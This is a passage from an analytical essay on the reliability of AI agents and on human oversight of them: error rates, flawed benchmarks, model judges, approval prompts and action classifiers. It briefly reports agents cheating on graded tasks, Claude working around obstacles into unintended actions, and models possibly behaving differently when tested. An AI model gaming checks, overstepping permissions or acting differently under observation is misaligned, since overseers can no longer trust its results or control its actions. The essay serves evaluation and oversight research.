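After a first mistake, agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Without an error message, they caught it in about one run in seven. A wrong step was also much more likely after another wrong step. In software engineering, 40.4% of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% after a correct one.

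Recovery depended on the kind of work. Software agents still solved the task in 72% of runs that contained a mistake. They usually overlooked the mistake in their own reasoning, but failing tests exposed it. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Two tasks that take a person equally long can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an agent because one gives clear feedback about errors.

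*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the median failure began only 18% of the way through the run. Under the half-life model, errors would usually come later. If an agent has a constant hazard and fails half of its runs, the median failure comes when a quarter of all runs have failed, which is ln 0.75/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.42 of the way through the task.

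The early median could reflect a falling hazard, but it has at least two other possible explanations. An agent that cannot do a task may go wrong almost immediately, so a mixture of possible and impossible tasks would also produce early errors. Failure can also lengthen a run, which makes the error fall earlier relative to the run's length. The mistake by the agent that waited 81 turns for a reply counts as early partly because the run continued for so long afterwards. A test for a falling hazard would have to measure how much of the task the agent had completed before its error, for example with checkpoints.

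Few studies relate the type of failure to task length. Rahman and colleagues found that 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run were new rather than the result of earlier mistakes, compared with 39% in the last third. This compares early and late steps of the same runs, so it does not show how failures on short and long tasks differ. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tests this more directly by building families of tasks with increasing numbers of steps and comparing the mix of failures at each length.

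### Choosing which transcripts to read

To separate the three explanations, readers should choose transcripts by how the agent did across all runs of a task, say eight. A task could count as easy if it takes people less than a tenth of the agent's 50% horizon, and hard if it takes them more than twice that horizon. For GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, easy tasks would take people under 14 minutes and hard ones over four and a half hours. The most informative tasks are easy ones the agent failed once, easy ones it failed every time, and hard ones it completed.

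| Tasks | What the transcripts contain | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, one failure in eight | An error at a step the agent got right in the other seven runs, equally common on short and long tasks | Slips |
| Easy, one failure in eight | The same kind of error, but more common the longer the task | Random error |
| Easy, eight failures | The agent gets stuck on the same thing every time | Task heterogeneity |
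| Easy, eight failures | Correct work that the grader rejects, or a task nobody could complete | A faulty task |
| Hard, at least one success | Work that is short or routine for the agent | Task heterogeneity, or a human time that is too long |
| Hard, at least one success | Long, genuine work, with failures at scattered steps in other runs | Random error |
| Hard, at least one success | An answer the agent looked up, or an exploited scoring program | Cheating or a leaked solution |

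Slips and faulty tasks lower the easy end of the curve in the same way, but they leave different patterns across the eight runs of each task. If an agent slips in 2% of its runs, about 14 of every 100 easy tasks will fail exactly once, and almost none will fail every time. If 2% of the tasks are faulty, two of every 100 will fail in all eight runs. A reader can therefore learn a lot by starting with a few transcripts.

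A single failed transcript can look the same whether the cause was a slip or random error. A misread file name may be a slip that could happen in any run, or a random error that becomes more likely in longer tasks because they give the model more chances to make it. To tell the two apart, the reader has to compare how often such errors occur on one-minute and ten-minute tasks. The location of the error doesn't settle the question either, since chance failures can cluster at one difficult step, as in Zhao's Tower of Hanoi pilot.

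When an agent succeeds at a hard task, the human completion time also needs checking. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* discusses a task written for HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Nobody had completed the task under timed conditions, so METR relied on an estimate. An agent that solved the "18-hour" version and failed the "10-hour" one would seem to have an odd gap in its abilities, but the cause would be the inaccurate time ratings.

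A sample chosen this way has a much higher share of failures than the full set of runs, so raw counts from it would be misleading. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, where people checked some transcripts that a model had flagged and some that it had not. They weighted each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection. If someone reads all 14 single failures but only 20 of 680 successful runs, each success should count 34 times.

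### Coding rules and agreement between readers

Readers need written rules before they start, or they will tend to find whichever explanation they expect. Rahman and colleagues' definition of a mistake is a good starting point. The agent must have committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time, and the decision must have led away from any path that could still solve the task. Hindsight doesn't count. For each transcript, the reader should then record the following:

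- the first wrong step and the kind of error
- whether the agent noticed it, and whether it repaired the damage
- whether the agent got through the same step in other runs
- whether the task, the grader or the infrastructure caused the failure
- any harm, including in runs that passed

Two people should code every transcript independently. When they judge whether the work was correct, they should not know how the grader scored it.

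The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of transcripts on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare labels. If each reader calls 5% of tasks faulty, they would agree on 90.5% of tasks by chance, so actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

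Trained readers agree fairly well when they label failures in transcripts. Rahman and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was, and a third annotator settled disagreements. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) had three people with software experience label failures in multi-agent systems after practising on examples. Their kappa for the main type of failure, calculated with a version for more than two readers, was 0.62. All three chose the same failing step in 74% of cases and at least two did in 96%, so a study with one reader would have missed the disagreement in about a quarter of cases.

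### Failures caused by tasks, graders and infrastructure

Some recorded failures are weak evidence of what an agent can do. The UK AI Security Institute studied transcripts of 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts per model and task. One model had an unusual number of transcripts about 800 messages long. Nearly all of its messages in them were refusals, which it usually entered through the tool for submitting answers. The model refused to work on the task in about 30% of its attempts, and the institute concluded that it could not tell whether the model was able to solve those tasks.

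Faulty graders can affect a large part of a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs that human experts had already screened for problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks.

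In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, although the task description never mentions that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

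Tests that reject correct work lower the top of the success curve and flatten the fitted curve, as slips do. With 82 flawed tasks out of 500, an agent that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

That 84% is only a rough ceiling, because some models had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that was specified in the software's later release notes but not in the task. The audit also covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could not reveal tests that accept wrong answers. Removing flawed tasks only from the failures makes an agent look better than it is.

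*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found an even higher share of flawed tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Two language models read the transcripts without seeing the grader's result, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors. Nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

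Without those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since each half of the benchmark has 25 tasks, pass^5 on the flawed half must have been about 1.6%. These tasks failed almost regardless of the agent, so repeated runs would have made them look too hard for every agent. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a scoring bug in METR's own HCAST tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

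Infrastructure can end a run before the agent finishes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* scanned 58 failed runs from one widely used collection and found that in 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written. Human annotators, who had labelled each failure with the agent responsible, usually blamed a different agent from the one the filter had stopped.

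Runs that METR fails for cheating need their own label. The agent may have been able to do the task honestly, so the failure is neither a slip nor evidence that the task was too hard. These failures lower the success curve at the easy end, while undetected cheating raises it at the hard end. Mohl and colleagues found a run in which GPT-5.4 had to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. It read the labels from the source code without running the programs.

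### From the first visible error to the cause

An error in a failed transcript may have had nothing to do with the failure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, used a language model to label 1,634 of the transcripts. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, tool errors appeared in 98% of the runs that solved nothing and in every run that solved at least part of its task. Someone who read only the failed transcripts might have concluded that tool errors were the main problem.

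Comparing failures with successes removes some of these false leads but still cannot establish a cause. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* acknowledges that its analysis cannot show whether correcting an error would have saved the run or only exposed another error. To find out, researchers would have to restore the agent and its environment to the moment of the error, correct it and let the run continue, which the project could not afford to do.

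A less demanding experiment would restart the agent several times from just before the error, without correcting anything. If the agent usually avoids the error and succeeds, the original failure was largely chance. If it makes the same error again, chance is a poor explanation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* did not run this experiment, but used a language model to estimate the result for 95 failed runs. The model labelled 35 as runs where restoring the agent's own state would have been enough, and 56 as runs where the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. If those labels are right, most of these failures were not random errors.

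In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, problems built up gradually and no single step was decisive. A scheme for classifying failures needs a category for these runs, or readers will arbitrarily pick a step to blame.

An agent's stated reasoning can mislead too. The agent in the simulated company kept writing that it was waiting for a reply, so a reader who relied on its comments would have blamed an unresponsive colleague. Written reasoning may also leave out what led to an action, and some models write very little. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, more than three-quarters of one model's comments were empty. An agent's actions and tool outputs are stronger evidence than its explanations.

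### How accurately language models read transcripts

Hardly anyone can read thousands of long transcripts, so most large studies use language models to do it. The models' accuracy depends on the question. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, people checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged transcripts and confirmed 87% to 100% of the flags. This measures precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not how many cases the model missed.

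The checks also did not cover obstacles in the environment, such as crashed browsers and missing software, which the model reader reported in 40% to 56% of failed runs on three benchmarks. Mohl and colleagues found that problems of this kind were the hardest for a model to judge. Some tasks leave out software on purpose because installing it is part of the work, and a model that hasn't been given this information will report a fault. Infrastructure could therefore have caused well under 40% of the failures.

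Mohl and colleagues compared two model readers with human judgements on several kinds of flaw. The table shows the easiest and hardest kinds. Sensitivity is the share of real flaws the model flagged, and specificity is the share of sound transcripts it did not flag.

| Flaw | Model reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task that the agent could pass by guessing | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% |
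| Task that the agent could pass by guessing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% |
| Broken tool or environment | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% |
| Broken tool or environment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% |

Even a specificity of 89% produces many false alarms when real flaws are rare. GPT-5.4's results for broken tools imply that only about one flag in six was correct. The human judgements are also imperfect, because the people who checked the flags could see the models' answers and may have missed flaws in long transcripts.

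Finding the first mistake is harder still. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to do this. At best, a model found it in 26.8% of failed software engineering runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. A four-billion-parameter model that they trained on human annotations did better than the much larger ones. Two models used as readers agreed poorly on the exact type of mistake (kappa of 0.30), but agreed better on which of ten broad families it belonged to (0.66).

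A study also needs more transcripts when its readers miss flaws. If a reader caught every flaw, 60 clean transcripts would rule out one that affects 5% of runs, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to rare failures. Mohl and colleagues assumed that people catch 80% of flaws and a model catches half, which raises the number to 75 transcripts for people and 120 for the model.

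## What each explanation implies for human oversight

Checking an agent's work takes time, so a check is worth making only if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the agent has made a mistake, *d* is the chance that the checker notices it, *L* is the loss if the mistake goes unnoticed, and *c* is the cost of the check. Under random error, *p* rises with the length of the task, and another attempt may succeed. If failures are slips, *p* is small and about the same everywhere, so checks belong where *L* is largest. Under task heterogeneity, *p* is close to 0 for some kinds of task and close to 1 for others, and the main job is to find out which are which.

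### Repeating the work

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs, and a company runs it three times on each task and takes the majority answer. If each run has an independent 80% chance of success, the majority is right about 90% of the time (51.2% for all three runs being right plus 38.4% for exactly two). With a checker that always recognises correct work, the company needs only one success in three, so it gets a correct result on about 99% of tasks (1 − 0.2³). But if the agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both methods give a correct result on only 80% of tasks.

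Real agents fall somewhere between failing at random and always failing on the same tasks. GPT-5 always completed about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon, sometimes completed another third, and never completed the rest. If it has an even chance on the tasks it sometimes completed, three tries with a perfect checker raise its overall success rate from 50% to 62.5%. If it had an even chance on every task, with each try independent, they would raise it to 87.5%.

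*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a weaker model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten tries at a problem would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. Calculated from its success rates on individual problems, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

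Without a checker, voting helps only on tasks where the agent is right more than half the time. If it is right 30% of the time and its wrong runs all give the same answer, a majority vote of three runs is right only 22% of the time. Voting also requires comparing answers. Two correct programs may share no lines, so a vote on software has to compare what the programs do.

When a task has many small steps with definite answers, voting at each step can work extremely well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes just over a million moves. Their system makes a separate call to a language model for each move and shows it only what it needs for that move. It repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and there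 is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If single calls are right 99% of the time, the system would probably make a mistake within the first hundred moves or so without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes gives it a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%, using about four calls per move. Meyerson and colleagues' system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

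The method fails if the model is usually wrong at even one kind of step, because voting then makes the wrong move nearly certain. It also requires someone to divide the task into steps in advance, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but often hard for a software project.

### Checking intermediate results

Checks during a task shorten the stretch of work that a single error can ruin. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a half-life of *h*, and someone checks its work after every stretch of length *L*. If the agent repeats any stretch that contains an error, each stretch takes 2^(*L*/*h*) attempts on average. A task of length *T* then requires *T* × 2^(*L*/*h*) of work and (*T*/*L*) × 2^(*L*/*h*) checks. The table shows the results for a four-hour task and an agent with a half-life of one hour, with work measured in human time.

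| Length of each stretch | Average attempts per stretch | Total work | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 16 | 64 hours | 16 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 8 hours | 8 |
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 4.8 hours | 19 |

Checking every hour instead of only at the end halves the number of checks and cuts the agent's work by seven-eighths. Checking every 15 minutes saves another three hours of work but more than doubles the number of checks, which is worthwhile if a program does the checking but usually not if a person does. Checking about every 1.4 half-lives minimizes the number of checks.

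The next stretch has to start from a result that someone has verified, as in Zhao's restarted arithmetic tasks. If the agent cannot do one stretch, restarting doesn't help, but the checks show where it is stuck. A person can then do that part and return the rest to the agent.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Reducing the number of interventions may save less time than expected. In his note for METR, Kwa predicts that an agent that needs half as many will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

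### Checkers that make mistakes

Unit tests, model judges and people all accept some wrong work and reject some correct work. Iyengar derived a formula for how much retrying helps with such a checker. Let *a* be the chance that a single try is correct and the checker accepts it, and let *s* be the chance that the checker accepts a try at all. If the agent makes *N* tries and submits one of the accepted results at random, it submits a correct result with probability

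$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

As *N* grows, this approaches *a*/*s*, the share of accepted results that are correct. More tries cannot raise it any further.

Suppose an agent retries each task until a checker accepts its result, and the checker accepts 90% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones. If the agent has an 80% chance of success on each try, it gets a correct result accepted within three tries 93% of the time, and unlimited tries raise that only to 95%. If its chance of success is 20%, the limit is 53%, so nearly half of the accepted results are wrong. On a task the agent can never do, the checker has an 89% chance of accepting a wrong result within ten tries, assuming its mistakes are independent.

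A result that passes only after many tries deserves suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the share of false passes rises with the number of tries a task needs. In programming experiments, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing. If a wrong program does more harm than a correct one does good, the best number for a weak model can be zero. A sensible rule is to allow a few tries and then give the task to a person.

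### Audits and slips

Random audits are a poor way to catch slips. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks and slips on one in 1,000, it makes about ten slips. A random audit of 500 tasks (5%) would miss any particular slip with probability 0.95, and all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Reviewers would have to check about 2,600 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding even one slip, and nearly all 10,000 to find nearly all the slips.

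Auditing the hardest tasks instead does not help reviewers find more slips. If slips are equally likely on all tasks, the hardest 5% contain about 5% of them, as would a random sample of the same size. Reviewers would find many ordinary failures among the hardest tasks, which may be useful.

An audit is better for estimating the rate of common failures. But an audit of 500 tasks that finds no slips rules out only slip rates above about 0.6%, which is six times the true rate in this example.

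### Checks placed by consequence

Since slips are about equally likely everywhere, the inequality at the start of the section implies that reviewers should check where a slip would do the most damage. Suppose a review takes five minutes, the agent slips in one task in 1,000 and the reviewer notices 80% of slips. The review is then worthwhile only if a slip would do damage equivalent to more than 5/(0.001 × 0.8) = 6,250 minutes of work, or about 104 hours. A review is therefore justified before the agent deletes a customer database or sends a large payment, but not for an edit that anyone can undo in ten minutes.

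If 200 of the 10,000 tasks involve an irreversible action, reviewing every one of those actions takes less than half as many reviews as the 5% audit. It also covers every slip that causes harm through such an action. The review has to come before the action, because an audit a week later would find deleted data too late to recover it.

Other measures reduce the loss without anyone having to notice the mistake. An agent with read-only access cannot delete a file. A staging system, a separate copy where people can inspect changes before they go live, keeps a bad change away from customers. If rebuilding lost data takes 1,000 hours and restoring it from a backup takes one, the backup removes 99.9% of the loss, though it doesn't prevent the mistake.

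These measures also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent from the rest of the system as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Staging delays good changes as well as bad ones. Backups cannot recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. Tight permissions put more obstacles in an agent's way, and some of the unintended actions Anthropic has reported began with Claude working around an obstacle.

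### What happens when people approve every action

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole job. The high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless, and users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

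Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. An automated classifier for irreversible, destructive or outward-directed actions blocked 89% of the same commands.

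If reviewers like these notice 13.6% of slips instead of 80%, a five-minute review saves time overall only when a slip would waste more than about 610 hours. Showing people fewer requests would probably help, but even testers early in their sessions missed five out of six dangerous commands.

The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, but would have caught about 16 if the two had failed independently. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

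The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to explain a change to its own product. Its data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

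Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience.

Checking every action automatically and having a person review the few that could do great damage looks better than asking a person about everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier's 11% miss rate is a reason to keep backups and limit permissions as well.

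### Routing work by type

When failures depend on the kind of task, the most useful step is to decide before the run whether the agent or a person should do it. A company can divide its work into types, test the agent on a sample of each, and assign people the types the agent does badly. Useful divisions are based on what makes tasks hard for an agent, such as the software it has to operate or whether it gets clear feedback about errors.

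Twenty tasks per type are enough to distinguish types the agent handles well from types it handles badly, but not to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one. If an agent completes 18 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 68% to 99%. If it completes five, the interval is 9% to 49%.

The twenty should be different tasks, because repeated runs add little. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of 20 test tasks was run four times. The score was still uncertain by about 24 percentage points either way, no better than one would expect from running each task once.

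Results by type also go out of date quickly. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that in March agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones without help. Both shares had at least doubled by October. A routing rule based on the March results would therefore have reserved for people many tasks that agents could do by October.

Anyone who reports an agent's reliability to the people who assign work should give the success rate for each type of task, the number of tasks behind it and the date. A single time horizon hides differences that matter for assigning work, such as the gap between monitoring and code-writing tasks at OpenAI.

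### Predicting success before a run

Predicting success task by task would allow finer routing, but the predictions are still weak. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, estimated the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks without running an agent on them, using the task descriptions and measures of language models' uncertainty when processing a written analysis of each task. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 when the method was trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on a benchmark excluded from training. Description length alone gave a correlation of about 0.1.

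A more common measure of such predictions is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Krsteski and Meyer warn that AUROC can make a method look better than it is when the data include several agents. In their data, a method that assigned every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because knowing which agents were better was enough to predict many results. They make this criticism of *Agent psychometrics* (2026), an earlier paper on coding tasks.

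Overseers can also ask a model how likely it is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate their chances on 100 difficult software tasks. Estimates made before a run had an AUROC of 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude succeeded on 27% of the tasks. If its estimates for successes and failures both followed normal distributions, attempting only the half it rated most likely to succeed would have raised its success rate to about 35%.

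Reviewing the finished code did not improve the models' predictions of success. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after review averaged 73%, but its success rate was 35%. Asking models to look for bugs rather than confirm that the code was correct reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code equally, so they were no better at distinguishing the two.

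Overconfidence matters most when an agent has to decide whether to decline a task. If a success earns *B* and a failure loses *C*, attempting the task is profitable on average only when the chance of success is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). When a failure loses twice what a success earns, the threshold is 67%. An agent that believes it has a 73% chance will attempt the task, but if the real chance is 35%, it will lose money on average. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) observed this pattern in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, where models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

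A model's doubts during a run are not a reliable signal either. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell as the work went on, about equally in successful and failed runs. Barkan and colleagues found that several models became more overconfident as they progressed.

Training can improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at every step of simulated household, text-adventure and shopping tasks. Its AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a predictor that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, so part of the improvement came from detecting long runs.

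Hathidara also measured separately two abilities that a single score combines. In live tests, the trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Its confidence is therefore more useful for routing tasks than for catching random errors. Other prediction methods use the model's internal activations (*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) or features of the whole run (*Agentic Confidence Calibration*, 2026). Both papers report better predictions than simpler methods gave.

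### Several programs with the same fault

Redundancy protects against failures only if the copies fail on different tasks. In the late 1970s, some engineers proposed having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

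Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and the worst failed in about 1% of them. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and in two tests eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one programmer overlooked a case in which three points lie on a straight line.

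Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could establish that the versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates aircraft need. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap, which makes the question topical again.

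### Models that check one another

Language models share faults as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are correlated, and more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

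In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel did no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

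Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, but people disagreed widely on a third of the items. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. A panel can also be useful even when its judges' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed each individual judge.

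For two checkers, the chance that both accept the same false claim depends on their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the correlation *r* between their errors:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, both would accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, and 4.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that would reduce the shared errors only to 3.3%, while halving one checker's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 2.9%. In their own data, changing families lowered the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements,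 but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

They also propose testing for shared errors without an answer key, by asking both checkers about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that all of them got wrong. Taking a vote among these models, or picking the best one for each problem, therefore could not score above 94.8%. Asking more models to judge an answer has a similar limit. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight model judges.

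Adding a different kind of check is likely to help more than adding another model of the same kind. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports that replacing one of seven model judges with a separate verification signal made the panel more accurate. All the gains came from close votes, which accounted for 199 of the panel's 569 errors. One dissenting vote cannot overturn a large majority, so evidence such as a failed test or a mismatch with the source data should be able to block a result by itself.

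### What the wrong assumption costs

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month, each of which would take a person one hour. The agent fails on 20% of its runs, either at random or always on the same 200 tasks, and each failure takes five hours to repair. In a separate case, the agent's only failure is that one run in 1,000 destroys data that take 1,000 hours to restore. If the agent runs each task once, without checks, each kind of failure takes about 1,000 hours a month to repair.

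The table shows the expected cost of three other arrangements, excluding computing costs. It assumes that people make no mistakes, that a check on irreversible actions catches 90% of the destructive slips, and that 50 tasks each need a six-minute check of this kind.

| Arrangement | Random error | The same 200 tasks always fail | Slips that destroy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no checks | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
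| Three runs and a majority vote | 520 hours | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours |
| People do the 200 tasks that seem weakest | 1,000 hours | 200 hours | 1,000 hours |
| A check on irreversible actions | 1,005 hours | 1,005 hours | 105 hours |

A company that assumes errors are random and pays for three runs to vote on each answer gains nothing if the failures are tied to particular tasks. Worse, the three runs will agree on every wrong answer, which may persuade people to stop checking. If the model makes destructive slips and the runs act on live systems, three runs will do three times the damage. Each run would need its own copy of the data for the vote to be safe.

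Routing tasks to people is just as wasteful when errors are random, because the 200 tasks that people take over are no more likely to fail than the others. Even when failures are confined to certain tasks, the 200-hour figure assumes that the company can identify all of those tasks. If the agent would have done half of the tasks assigned to people correctly, the figure rises to 700 hours.

Before choosing, the company could run a sample of its own tasks several times each, which would distinguish the first two columns with little effort. It would learn almost nothing from the sample about a slip that occurs once in 1,000 runs, so the check on irreversible actions is worth the five hours whatever the results. Test results may also not carry over to real use if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.
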